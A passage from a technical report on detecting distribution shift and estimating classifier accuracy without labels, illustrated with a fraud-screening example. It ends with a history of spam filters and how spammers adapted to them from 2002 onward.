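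By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.2 or 0.25 calls for action. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, give lower limits of 0.02 and 0.10. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people apply such limits without considering how often the limits cause false alarms or miss real changes.

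### How large PSI gets by chance

Two samples from an unchanged population still differ a little. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo that describes how much. With *n* reference cases, *m* current cases and *k* bins, the quantity

[*nm*/(*n* + *m*)] × PSI

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The average of that distribution is *k* − 1, so chance alone produces a PSI of about (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). The table applies this to ten bins and two samples of equal size.

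| Cases in each sample | Expected PSI with no change | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Limit that gives 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.045 | 1.8% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | almost 0 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | almost 0 | 0.000034 |

A fixed limit of 0.1 therefore causes constant alarms at a small shop and almost no false alarms at a large bank. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, simulated a million samples from an unchanged population at each of four sizes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 cases, and PSI never reached 0.1. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) likewise finds that the usual approach signals a need for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

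An operator who calculates a proper limit can still scale PSI incorrectly. If the reference sample is enormous, 1/*n* is negligible and *m* × PSI is a good enough statistic. If the two samples are the same size, this shortcut doubles the statistic, which raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32% in Ba's simulations with five bins. With a reference sample ten times the size of the current one, the formula gives only about 7%. For samples of 500 and 1,000 cases, Ba reports about 18% whichever is the reference. The formula gives the same rate when the reference sample is the larger one, but 53% when it is the smaller.

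Sudjianto and Burakov propose another test, which divides PSI by a standard error and treats the result as a normal variable with a mean of zero. But PSI can't be negative, and Ba shows that this kind of ratio is not normally distributed when the population is stable. For two samples of equal size, the square of their ratio follows the same chi-square distribution as before. With ten bins, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time would raise them about 97% of the time.

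### False alarms on quiet days

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms in a simulated month of monitoring. The data were about 30,000 records from a standard dataset on adults' incomes, with 14 features such as age. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh used ten bins and a PSI limit of 0.2, and repeated the month five times for each batch size.

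The table compares the results with the chi-square formula, which assumes a very large reference sample. The column for 14 features also assumes that the features vary independently.

| Cases per day | Expected PSI | Alarm days in 30, one feature (formula) | Alarm days in 30, any of 14 features (formula) | Alarm days in 30 (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29 |
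| 150 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.6 |

Under both the formula and the measurements, small batches cause alarms almost daily and larger ones stop them, but the measured alarms continue at larger batch sizes than the formula predicts. At 150 cases a day, the formula predicts an alarm about once in five months, whereas Singh's detector raised one on two days out of five.

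Rare categories may explain the difference. The chi-square approximation needs an expected count of at least 5 in every bin, according to Ba, and a category that makes up 1% of the data has an expected count of 1 in a batch of 100. If such a bin is empty, PSI becomes infinite, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*. Software usually substitutes a small number for the zero, and the alarm depends partly on which number it uses. Singh doesn't explain how the detector handled empty bins or how it combined 14 features into one daily alarm, so the exact batch size at which PSI becomes reliable may not carry over to other systems.

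Singh also tried the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which works without bins. At every possible score, it compares the share of cases at or below that score in the two samples, and its statistic is the largest gap:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

Here *F* and *G* are the cumulative shares in the reference and current samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on at most 0.4 days in 30, even with batches of 50. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by 20 years, using 200 cases a day, the test raised an alarm on 90% of the shifted days and PSI on 84%. For a 5-year shift, the figures were 30% and 40%. Maximum mean discrepancy, a more elaborate test that compares all the features together, never detected the shift in age.

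The low false-alarm count is puzzling, because a single test at the 5% level should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. With fourteen independent tests, about half of all days should have at least one. The usual way to reduce false alarms from multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among them. Singh concludes that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results don't support this, because they show the same number of alarms with and without it. When there are many features, Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

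### A serious evasion with a tiny PSI

In the running example, suppose again that most fraudsters learn to make payments that score like good ones, so that the bank catches 2,000 frauds a day instead of 8,000. With the two automatic bands and the review band as bins, PSI looks like this:

| Band | Share before | Share after | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 0.899% | 0.299% | 0.0066 |
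| Review | 2.000% | 1.901% | 0.00005 |
| Approving | 97.101% | 97.800% | 0.00005 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0067 |

The bank has lost three quarters of its automatic fraud detection, but PSI is only about 0.007, far below even the strictest commonly used limit. Fraud makes up only 1% of the traffic, so it can't move PSI much. Even if every fraudster evaded the model, PSI would be only about 0.018.

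With ten bins of equal size, the top bin holds 100,000 payments, most of which the bank neither blocks nor reviews, and PSI falls to about 0.0005. Wide bins can also hide a large change completely. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bins that each held 10% of customers now alternate between 5% and 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.275. Merging neighboring bins into five leaves 20% of customers in each bin both before and after the change, so PSI is zero.

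The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does better in this case, but only because the bank is large. The biggest gap between the cumulative shares is about 0.7 percentage points. With two samples of a million payments each, a gap of 0.2 points is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. With 10,000 payments in each sample, the gap would have to be 1.9 points, so a shop with samples that small and the same problem would get no alarm.

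### Counting cases near the threshold

The bank could count blocked payments. The count falls from 8,990 to 2,990, while chance alone would usually move it by about 100. Even the shop with 10,000 payments a day would notice the drop, because its blocks would fall from 90 to 30 and chance would rarely move them by more than 20. Real traffic also varies with weekends, holidays and sales, so the operator should compare each day with similar days.

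Counting the payments that score just below the threshold can help explain the drop. Suppose 1,500 payments a day normally score between 0.80 and 0.90. If 6,000 frauds now score slightly under 0.90 instead of above it, that count rises to 7,500. PSI would still be only about 0.016, even with a separate bin for these scores. If the fraudsters had quit instead, the count would not rise. These scores are also in the review band, so analysts would soon see what kind of payment was causing the rise. But perfectly disguised frauds would score like legitimate payments and would not cause this rise.

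*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) turned this idea into a general method that tracks the share of cases in the *margin*, the region where the classifier is uncertain. For a group of models trained on different features, the margin consists of the cases on which the models disagree. In tests on ten datasets, including four from cybersecurity, the method performed about as well as a detector with full access to labels and raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor the features.

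They argue that a monitor should take the classifier into account because the same change in the data can ruin one model and leave another unaffected if the two rely on different features. Needless alarms also waste money because someone has to label cases to check them, and an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose to drive up that expense. However, the margin of an ordinary classifier lies around the point where the two classes are equally likely, so a bank that blocks at 0.90 would have to watch the scores around 0.90 instead.

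The operator can't tell from an alarm alone which way to move the threshold. The system in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) monitors the stream of scores and, after an alarm, uses a second model to identify the features that set the unusual cases apart. These features may help the operator distinguish a fraud attack from a popular sale item or a missing data field.

### Adding up small changes

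A daily limit easily misses a change that is small but persistent. Sequential detectors accumulate evidence over many days. The best known is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. To detect a fall in blocked payments, the bank updates a running total each day:

new total = max(0, old total + today's shortfall − allowance)

Each day's shortfall is the usual number of blocks minus that day's number. The bank subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, so days with more blocks than usual can't offset later shortfalls. The bank raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

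Suppose the daily number of blocks normally varies with a standard deviation of 300, and evasion lowers it by 450 a day. A rule that raises an alarm when a single day is 900 below normal would take about 15 days on average to detect this. With an allowance of 225 and a limit of 1,500, the CUSUM total grows by about 225 a day, so it reaches the limit and raises the alarm after roughly a week.

Related detectors differ mainly in how they treat older data. The Page–Hinkley test compares the running total with its own lowest point. An exponentially weighted moving average gives less weight to older days. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, lengthens it while they are stable and shortens it when two parts of the window have clearly different averages. Sethi and Kantardzic describe all of these as methods for tracking a model's errors, which requires labels. The bank can apply them to the number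 of blocks instead, but then they detect a change in blocking, which may or may not mean more errors.

The choice of reference period affects all these methods. If the bank replaces its reference every week, fraudsters who change their payments slowly enough may never trigger an alarm, because each week's lower count becomes the reference for the next. A fixed reference avoids this, but innocent changes also build up over time and eventually trigger alarms.

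### Whether exact stability is the right hypothesis

At a large bank with a million payments a day, the chi-square limit of 0.000034 would catch the evasion at once, but it would also produce an alarm on most ordinary days. Du Pisanie and Visagie argue that the test is wrong to check for any change at all, because no real population stays exactly the same and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference.

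They simulated 100,000 customers in ten bins, with one bin's share falling from 10% to 9.5% and another's rising from 10% to 10.5%. The test rejected stability 99.99% of the time, although they believe most practitioners would call this population stable. They report nearly the same rate for an even smaller change, with bins alternating between 9.9% and 10.1%, but the chi-square approximation suggests the rate in this case should be a little over half. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the same problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, it rejects stability in a sample of 100,000 when the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%.

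The replacement that du Pisanie and Visagie propose allows each bin to change by up to a fraction δ of its original size. The operator chooses δ according to how costly an outdated model would be. The statistic is the largest relative change in any bin:

*T* = max |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| / *q*ᵢ

Sampling error can push *T* above δ even if the true change is acceptable, so small samples need a higher limit. If the test includes six of ten bins and δ is 20%, the limit is 43.0% with 1,000 cases, 27.2% with 10,000 and 20.7% with a million. The operator can leave out bins that don't matter to the decision, such as those for applicants who would never get a loan.

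This measure suits the fraud example because it compares each band's change with that band's own size. The blocking band shrinks by 67%, far more than a tolerance of 20%, while the review band shrinks by 5% and the approving band grows by less than 1%. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that this also makes the measure fluctuate a lot when there are many small bins. They suggest using several values of δ, with a lower one to prompt an investigation and a higher one to prompt a new model.

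Some measures that tolerate small changes would miss the evasion. Du Pisanie and colleagues also propose a weighted average of the changes, with an alarm level of 0.1, and a measure of how much the two distributions overlap. In the fraud example, the average is 0.04 and the overlap is 99.3%, so by both measures little has changed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* instead uses a chi-square test with the operator's tolerance for change built into its limits.

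All these measures compare only how many cases fall in each bin, so they can miss concept shift. Du Pisanie and Visagie give the example of an economic downturn in which the share of applicants at each score stays the same, but more applicants default at every score. They deliberately leave such changes to other measures.

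## Estimating accuracy without labels

The bank can't tell from an alarm about changed scores whether its decisions have become worse. Several methods therefore estimate the error rate from unlabeled cases. All of them use something learned from old labeled cases and assume it still holds.

### Average confidence

The simplest method averages the model's confidence. With two classes, the confidence of a decision is the score or one minus the score, whichever is larger, so payments that score 0.98 and 0.02 both have a confidence of 0.98. If the model is calibrated and its average confidence is 0.9, about 90% of its decisions should be right.

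Average confidence usually overestimates accuracy after a shift, because confidence tends to fall less than accuracy. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. Averaging confidence amounts to measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and its own decisions, and they prove that no other set of labels, including the true ones, is closer to those probabilities.

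They also prove that the error rate is at least as large as the gap between the predicted and true shares of each class. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and the system blocks only 0.3%, at least 0.7% of all payments must be frauds that it failed to block. The bank has to know the fraud rate to use this bound. Zang and colleagues take the class shares from the training data, which may suit radar but not fraud, because the fraud rate often changes.

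*Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the average with a count:

1. Measure the error rate on old labelled cases, for example 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, for example 0.70.
3. Count the new cases below 0.70. If they make up 16% of the total, the estimated error rate is 16%.

The method uses the 0.70 threshold only to estimate accuracy, and the cutoff for blocking is separate. Each confidence level must have the same error rate as before, but confidence doesn't need to equal the probability of being right.

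### Estimating precision from scores

Overall accuracy is not very useful in fraud screening, because a system that approved every payment in the running example would be right 99% of the time. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes a way to estimate all four cells of the table of blocked and unblocked cases. A blocked payment with a score of 0.95 counts as 0.95 of a caught fraud and 0.05 of a wrongly blocked good payment. An approved payment with a score of 0.01 counts as 0.01 of a missed fraud and 0.99 of a correct approval. Estimated precision is therefore the average score of the blocked payments.

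The table applies this to 100 blocked payments, first with calibrated scores and then with overconfident ones.

| Score | Payments blocked | Frauds if calibrated | True fraud rate if overconfident | Frauds if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 90% | 45 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 75% | 15 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 27 | 60% | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | | 78 |

The 95% precision estimate is correct when the scores are calibrated, but overconfident scores can give the same estimate when the true precision is 78%. The bank has then wrongly blocked 22 of every 100 customers it blocked, instead of 5.

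The estimate also can't fall below 90%, however many of the blocked payments are good, because it is the average of their scores and every blocked payment scores at least 0.90. In the running example, precision fell to 67% when most fraudsters evaded the model, but this method would still have estimated it at above 90%.

### Reweighting old cases and comparing models

*Importance weighting* uses old labelled cases but gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose gift-card purchases used to make up 10% of blocked payments and now make up 30%. In the old data, 60% of blocked gift-card purchases were fraudulent, compared with 95% of other blocked payments. Precision was therefore 91.5% under the old mix, and the estimate for the new mix is 84.5%. This estimate is right if blocked payments of each kind are still as likely to be fraudulent as before.

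Another method trains a second model on the same data and counts how often the two disagree on new cases. Zang and colleagues warn that this misses the errors that both models make. With two classes, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. If each has an error rate *e* and they are wrong together on a share *s* of cases, then:

disagreement = 2(*e* − *s*)

The rate at which two models disagree equals their error rate only if they share exactly half of their errors. If each is wrong on 10% of cases and they share errors on 9%, they disagree on just 2%. Models trained on the same past frauds are likely to make many of the same errors.

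### Tests of the estimates

An operator may only want to know whether accuracy has dropped by more than an acceptable margin. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) present a test for this in *Suitability Filter*. They train a simple model on labelled cases to predict whether each of the classifier's decisions is right, using 12 measures of its output. They then compare the model's average prediction on new and old data. They start from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, and declare the classifier suitable only if the evidence is strong enough to reject this. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

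They ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy had dropped by at least 3 percentage points, and the filter never rated the classifier suitable. It wrongly did so in a few cases where the drop was smaller. It often returned an inconclusive result even when accuracy was up to 3 points higher on the new data.

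These results apply to covariate shift. Pouget and colleagues say that the filter doesn't cover label shift and measures only average accuracy. They also assume that nobody is trying to deceive it. All three limitations can apply to a fraud screen.

When some classes are rare, a single correction for overconfidence can make average confidence match overall accuracy while leaving the model too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects confidence separately for each predicted class.

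They tested it under 197 shifts on two sets of small photographs and one set of skin-lesion images. The table shows the estimates' average error, in percentage points, across four ways of correcting confidence.

| Quantity estimated | Same correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| True positive rate | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |

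Combining several methods reduced the error to 3.1 points for accuracy and 24.1 points for precision. An error that large could make a precision of 67% look like 91%. One of the datasets had 100 classes, some with very few examples, so the error might be smaller for a fraud model with two classes. But Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues consider the precision estimate reasonably reliable only if the base rate has stayed similar and positive cases are not extremely rare. Otherwise they recommend checking it against a modest labelled sample.

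An operator who tests for harm every day also has to limit false alarms from the repeated tests. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) solved this with a sequential test that caps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The test measures actual errors, so it needs labels.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the labels with a second model's predictions of which cases the first model is likely to get wrong. These predictions don't have to be accurate as long as they rank most cases correctly, from least to most likely to be wrong. Ranking cases is easier than estimating an error rate, but a fraudster who makes risky payments look safe changes the ranking.

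### Data faults that look like new customers

The features may also change because the software records them incorrectly. For example, a database fault could set every customer's number of past purchases to zero, so loyal customers look like new ones. Importance weighting would then give more weight to customers who really are new, whose risk differs from that of loyal customers.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), using a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. When users actually became less active, the F1 estimate from importance weighting was off by only 0.01. When a simulated fault erased the activity data of half the users, the estimate was off by 0.16, while assuming that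 nothing had changed gave an error of only 0.09.

An alternative that pairs new cases with old ones and reuses the old labels had the opposite problem. Its accuracy estimate was off by 0.05 under the fault, but by 0.41 when behavior had really changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old labelled data. If records show that a field is now missing for 30% of customers, they remove it from 30% of the old cases and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the old cases using only features that the fault didn't affect, run the model and compare its decisions with the known labels.

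The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, in tests with missing data.

| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Subscription cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce fault and population change | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method wasn't always best. Assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error for the F1 score on loan defaults. The researchers also introduced the faults and told the method about them, whereas an operator would first have to find them.

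Over 12 simulated weeks of the subscription service, the method helped to rank repairs. In week 6, a failed database join affected many users, but fixing it would have gained little. Correcting a changed payment code would have gained the most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance that the simulated faults had not caused. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled in a week, and Leest and colleagues couldn't establish why. The true outcomes took 37 days to arrive.

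### What unlabeled cases can't reveal

Suppose an online shop that has delivered its goods for years stops shipping but keeps taking orders. The same customers place the same kinds of orders, so the payments look the same, but many of them are now fraudulent. Average confidence doesn't change, importance weighting gives every old case a weight of 1, and two models disagree no more often than before.

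*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that no better method could succeed. The proof is about images, but its logic applies to payments too. Like Deng's argument, it compares two possible worlds in which cases have the same features but different labels. If the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, any attempt to distinguish them using only the features will be wrong half the time, however large the sample.

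The same limit applies to guarantees for a single class, such as catching 90% of fraud. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that unlabeled cases don't restrict how features relate to labels, so they can't support a useful guarantee of this kind without further assumptions.

Assumptions such as label shift can make the problem solvable. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) points out that under label shift, any change in the features must come from a change in the base rate. The flag-rate formula relies on this, so fraud can appear to fall when fraudsters are evading detection.

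Information from outside the model's features can also help. In the example of the dishonest shop, the bank might notice that deliveries have stopped or that customers are complaining.

### Why evasion tends to be invisible

Fraudsters who want the system to approve their payments have to imitate payments it already approves. Their payments then resemble the most common kinds of good payment, so even a large number of frauds barely changes the overall distribution of payments.

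In the running example, the evasion raised the number of frauds approved without review from 500 to 7,486. If the scores of approved payments were calibrated before the evasion, adding them up would still give an estimate of about 500, because the disguised payments score like good ones.

Fraudsters make this worse through trial and error. They drop the disguises that fail and repeat the ones that work, so the surviving frauds are those the model wrongly approves with high confidence. A second model trained on the same old cases may well approve them too, and a model trained to predict the first model's errors has no examples of the new disguises to learn from.

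Evasion usually changes the features at least slightly, so the impossibility proof doesn't strictly apply to most real cases. A monitor may detect the change, especially if it uses data that the fraud model ignores, such as how many accounts share a device. But estimating how many of the new payments are fraudulent still requires labels or an assumption.

### Adding a few labels

A small labelled sample can show how far an estimate is off. Pouget and colleagues suggest using one to adjust the margin of their filter. Suppose the bank tolerates a 5-point drop in accuracy, and labels show that the filter overestimates accuracy by 1 point on old data and 4 points on new data. The filter then underestimates the drop by 3 points, so the bank should reduce the margin to 2 points. They didn't use this correction in their experiments, and they warn that a small sample may not represent live traffic.

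A single estimate can also use both labeled and unlabeled cases. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) did this for one classifier and derived confidence bounds for its precision. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several classifiers that score the same cases.

The method assumes that each true class produces its own pattern of scores. It guesses a label for each unlabeled case, estimates each class's pattern, uses the patterns to revise the guesses, and repeats the last two steps. The labeled cases keep their true labels throughout. Finally, it calculates accuracy or any other measure from the real and estimated labels.

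The researchers tested the method on five two-class tasks, including detecting toxic comments. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, its estimates of accuracy were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. Its estimates of calibration error were as accurate as those from 539 labelled cases alone. Its advantage over using only the labelled cases shrank as labels were added, from a 5.6-fold reduction in error with 20 labels to a 1.6-fold reduction with 100.

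The method was least accurate when estimating the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the tradeoff between precision and the true positive rate across all cutoffs. Those estimates were off by 8.5 points on average. The method also did worse when fitted to one classifier at a time, so a bank with a single fraud model would benefit less.

In these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled cases came from the same distribution, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave shifts between them to future work. A bank therefore can't expect the same accuracy if it combines last year's labels with today's payments. It needs labels for a random sample of current payments, which it can get through audits.

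Twenty labels are also very few when fraud is rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of containing any fraud. After the evasion in the running example, the bank would have to label about 390 randomly chosen approved payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fraud, disguised or ordinary.

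## The spam filtering record, 2002 to 2026

Email providers learn about their mistakes much sooner than banks do, because most people recognize spam on sight and some report it within minutes. But spammers learn quickly too, since anyone can open an email account and check which test messages reach the inbox. Spam filtering probably has the longest public record of people adapting to an automatic threshold, although most of the figures come from the people who built the filters.

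### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

Paul Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing rules to catch spam, such as one against the word "click". The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more good mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) instead proposed a filter that learns from examples.

His own filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It gave each word a spam probability:

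*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

Here *b* and *g* are how many times the word occurs in spam and in good mail, and *B* and *G* are how many messages of each kind there are. Graham doubled *g* to make the filter less likely to block good mail. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail gets 0.05/(0.05 + 0.005), or 0.91. Words that occurred only in the spam got 0.99, words that occurred only in the good mail got 0.01, and words the filter had never seen got 0.4.

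For each new message, the filter picked the 15 words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined those probabilities by Bayes' rule, treating each word as independent evidence. If the probabilities are converted to odds, combining them only takes multiplication. The table shows this calculation for a short invented message, "Sorry madam, very valuable investment", using word probabilities from Graham's filter.

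| Word | Spam probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | 99 |
| investment | 0.857 | 5.98 |
| valuable | 0.823 | 4.67 |
| very | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| sorry | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| All five | 0.98 | 43 |

Graham treated mail scoring above 0.9 as spam, so the filter would block this message. Without the word "madam", the odds of spam would fall to 0.43 and the score to 0.30, so the message would get through.

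Few real messages scored near the middle. If all 15 words have a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, the score is always at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, because 15 is odd and one side must have at least one more word than the other. Words that tend to occur together, such as "mortgage" and "lenders", make the scores even more extreme, because the filter counts much the same evidence twice.

Graham therefore thought it hardly mattered where he put the threshold. A review band between 0.1 and 0.9 would have been almost empty, and a lower cutoff would have caught little more spam. For example, one spam message got through because it happened to mention programming languages and a friend's name. The word probabilities he printed for it combine to a score below one in a trillion.

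The filter also ignored the base rate. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) explains that the share of spam in his mail changed too much from hour to hour to be useful. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that half of all mail is spam. If the true share is 80%, the odds of spam should be four times as high, but this changes the decision only for messages that score between 0.69 and 0.9. Because the filter's scores were so extreme, the base rate made little difference, unlike in the payment example, where a change in it called for a new cutoff.

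### The first year of evasion

In August 2002, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had not blocked any good mail. Between December 10, 2002 and January 10, 2003, it missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. By then it had blocked 5 of about 7,740 good messages. One was from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals, which the filter had just started to treat differently from lowercase.

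As such filters became common, spammers began to write messages to get past them. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reviewed their tricks a year after his first essay, when his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

Misspelling words made spam easier to catch. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, which in odds made the misspelling about 77 times stronger evidence of spam. To get through, a spammer would have needed misspellings that were nearly all new, because the filter added each one to its word list when it caught a message. Sending the text as an image didn't work either, because the filter could still identify the message from the code that displays the image, especially the web address in it.

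Spammers also added random dictionary words or passages from books and news articles. Most random words were new to the filter, so it scored them close to neutral, and the passages didn't resemble Graham's own mail. Lowd and Meek later showed that well-chosen words can get spam past a filter, but spammers had to test messages against the filter to find the best ones. Only Graham could run such tests on the filter he had trained on his own mail.

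Most of the spam that Graham's filter still missed was a short neutral sentence and a link. He found this encouraging because spammers had moved the sales pitch to a website, and each extra click loses them customers.

These rates describe one person's mail, and Graham both built the filter and judged its mistakes. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports slightly lower accuracy for another user with a similar program: 95% after a day, 97% after a week and nearly 99% after two months.

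### Changing amounts, words and costs

Researchers at the time often tested filters on a fixed collection of messages. Fawcett (2003), in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, argued that this left out much of the problem. In one user's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month, a 19-fold change in the odds of spam. Fawcett calculated that if blocking a good message is ten times as bad as delivering a spam message, this variation covers nearly half of the possible combinations of spam share and relative harm of the two errors. The best filter may therefore change from day to day as the share of spam changes.

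The words in spam also changed, and much of the change reflected what spammers were selling rather than attempts at evasion. Fawcett tested which terms became unusually frequent in each week of a 2002 spam archive. Words such as "free" and "click" came back throughout the year, while "Nigeria" and "Lagos" surged in week 18 with a wave of letters about money in Nigerian bank accounts. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and the words in those ads lost most of their predictive value when the campaign ended.

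Nobody knew the right threshold, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as delivering a spam message, the filter should block when the probability of spam exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A λ of 9 gives a cutoff of 0.9, and a λ of 999 gives 0.999. Carpinter and Hunt, in *Tightening the net*, note that researchers often use these two values but that no evidence supports either. Fawcett wanted users to specify how much worse one mistake is than the other, because only they know how much losing a message would harm them.

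### Filter rules that went out of date

Many organizations used SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points for suspicious features and usually treats a message as spam if the total exceeds 5. Its rules are public, so spammers could test their messages against them before sending. By early 2003, Graham had found a company that offered this test as a service.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They turned off all checks that relied on outside information, such as lists of known spam servers. The rules introduced in each version except the newest matched less and less spam after that version's release. The version from January 2007 was the best of the six for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less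 than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Some tricks nearly disappeared after SpamAssassin added a rule against them, while others became more common. The table shows the share of spam messages that used each trick.

| Feature of the message | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
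| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with four numbers for a name | 2% | 9% |

Calais Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers noticed the rules and changed their methods. That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because developers write rules against whatever is common at the time, and common spam tricks would fade even without the rules. The difference between tricks may also reflect how hard each one is to give up. A spammer can easily correct a date, but one who sends from thousands of infected home computers can't easily change how those computers identify themselves.

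Some old spam persisted. In 2010, the newest filter version worked best on only about 60% of messages, and each older version still worked best on some. A filter that stops checking for old tricks to make room for new ones may let old spam back in, so Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters.

### Retraining at Hotmail

Graham doubted that one filter shared by many users would keep working, because spammers could adjust each message until it passed. The large email providers built such filters anyway, and had far more examples to learn from. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes how this worked at Microsoft, which ran Hotmail.

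Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labeled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. The sample included mail that the filter would not have flagged for review, so it worked like the random audits a bank needs.

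Better learning methods also helped. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, methods that set all the word weights together, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, can halve the amount of spam that gets past a naive Bayes filter such as Graham's. These methods used to be slow, but by 2007 they could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. But logistic regression is essentially the maximum entropy method that Lowd and Meek tested, which was easier than naive Bayes for an attacker with feedback to beat, so an accurate filter still needed frequent retraining.

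Spammers dropped tricks that filters learned to catch and made more use of those that were harder to detect. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with HTML codes that look normal on the screen. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so filters learned to catch it, and by 2004 the share had fallen to 0%. Splitting words with invisible HTML tags is harder to detect because there are many ways to do it, and the share of spam using this trick rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

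Spammers first sent image spam by putting their text in pictures stored on the web, so providers blocked most web images. Spammers then attached the pictures to the messages, and providers began comparing them with pictures from known spam. In response, spammers varied each picture slightly or cut it into pieces that the email program reassembled. Software that reads text in pictures was too slow to run on every message, and probably not accurate enough.

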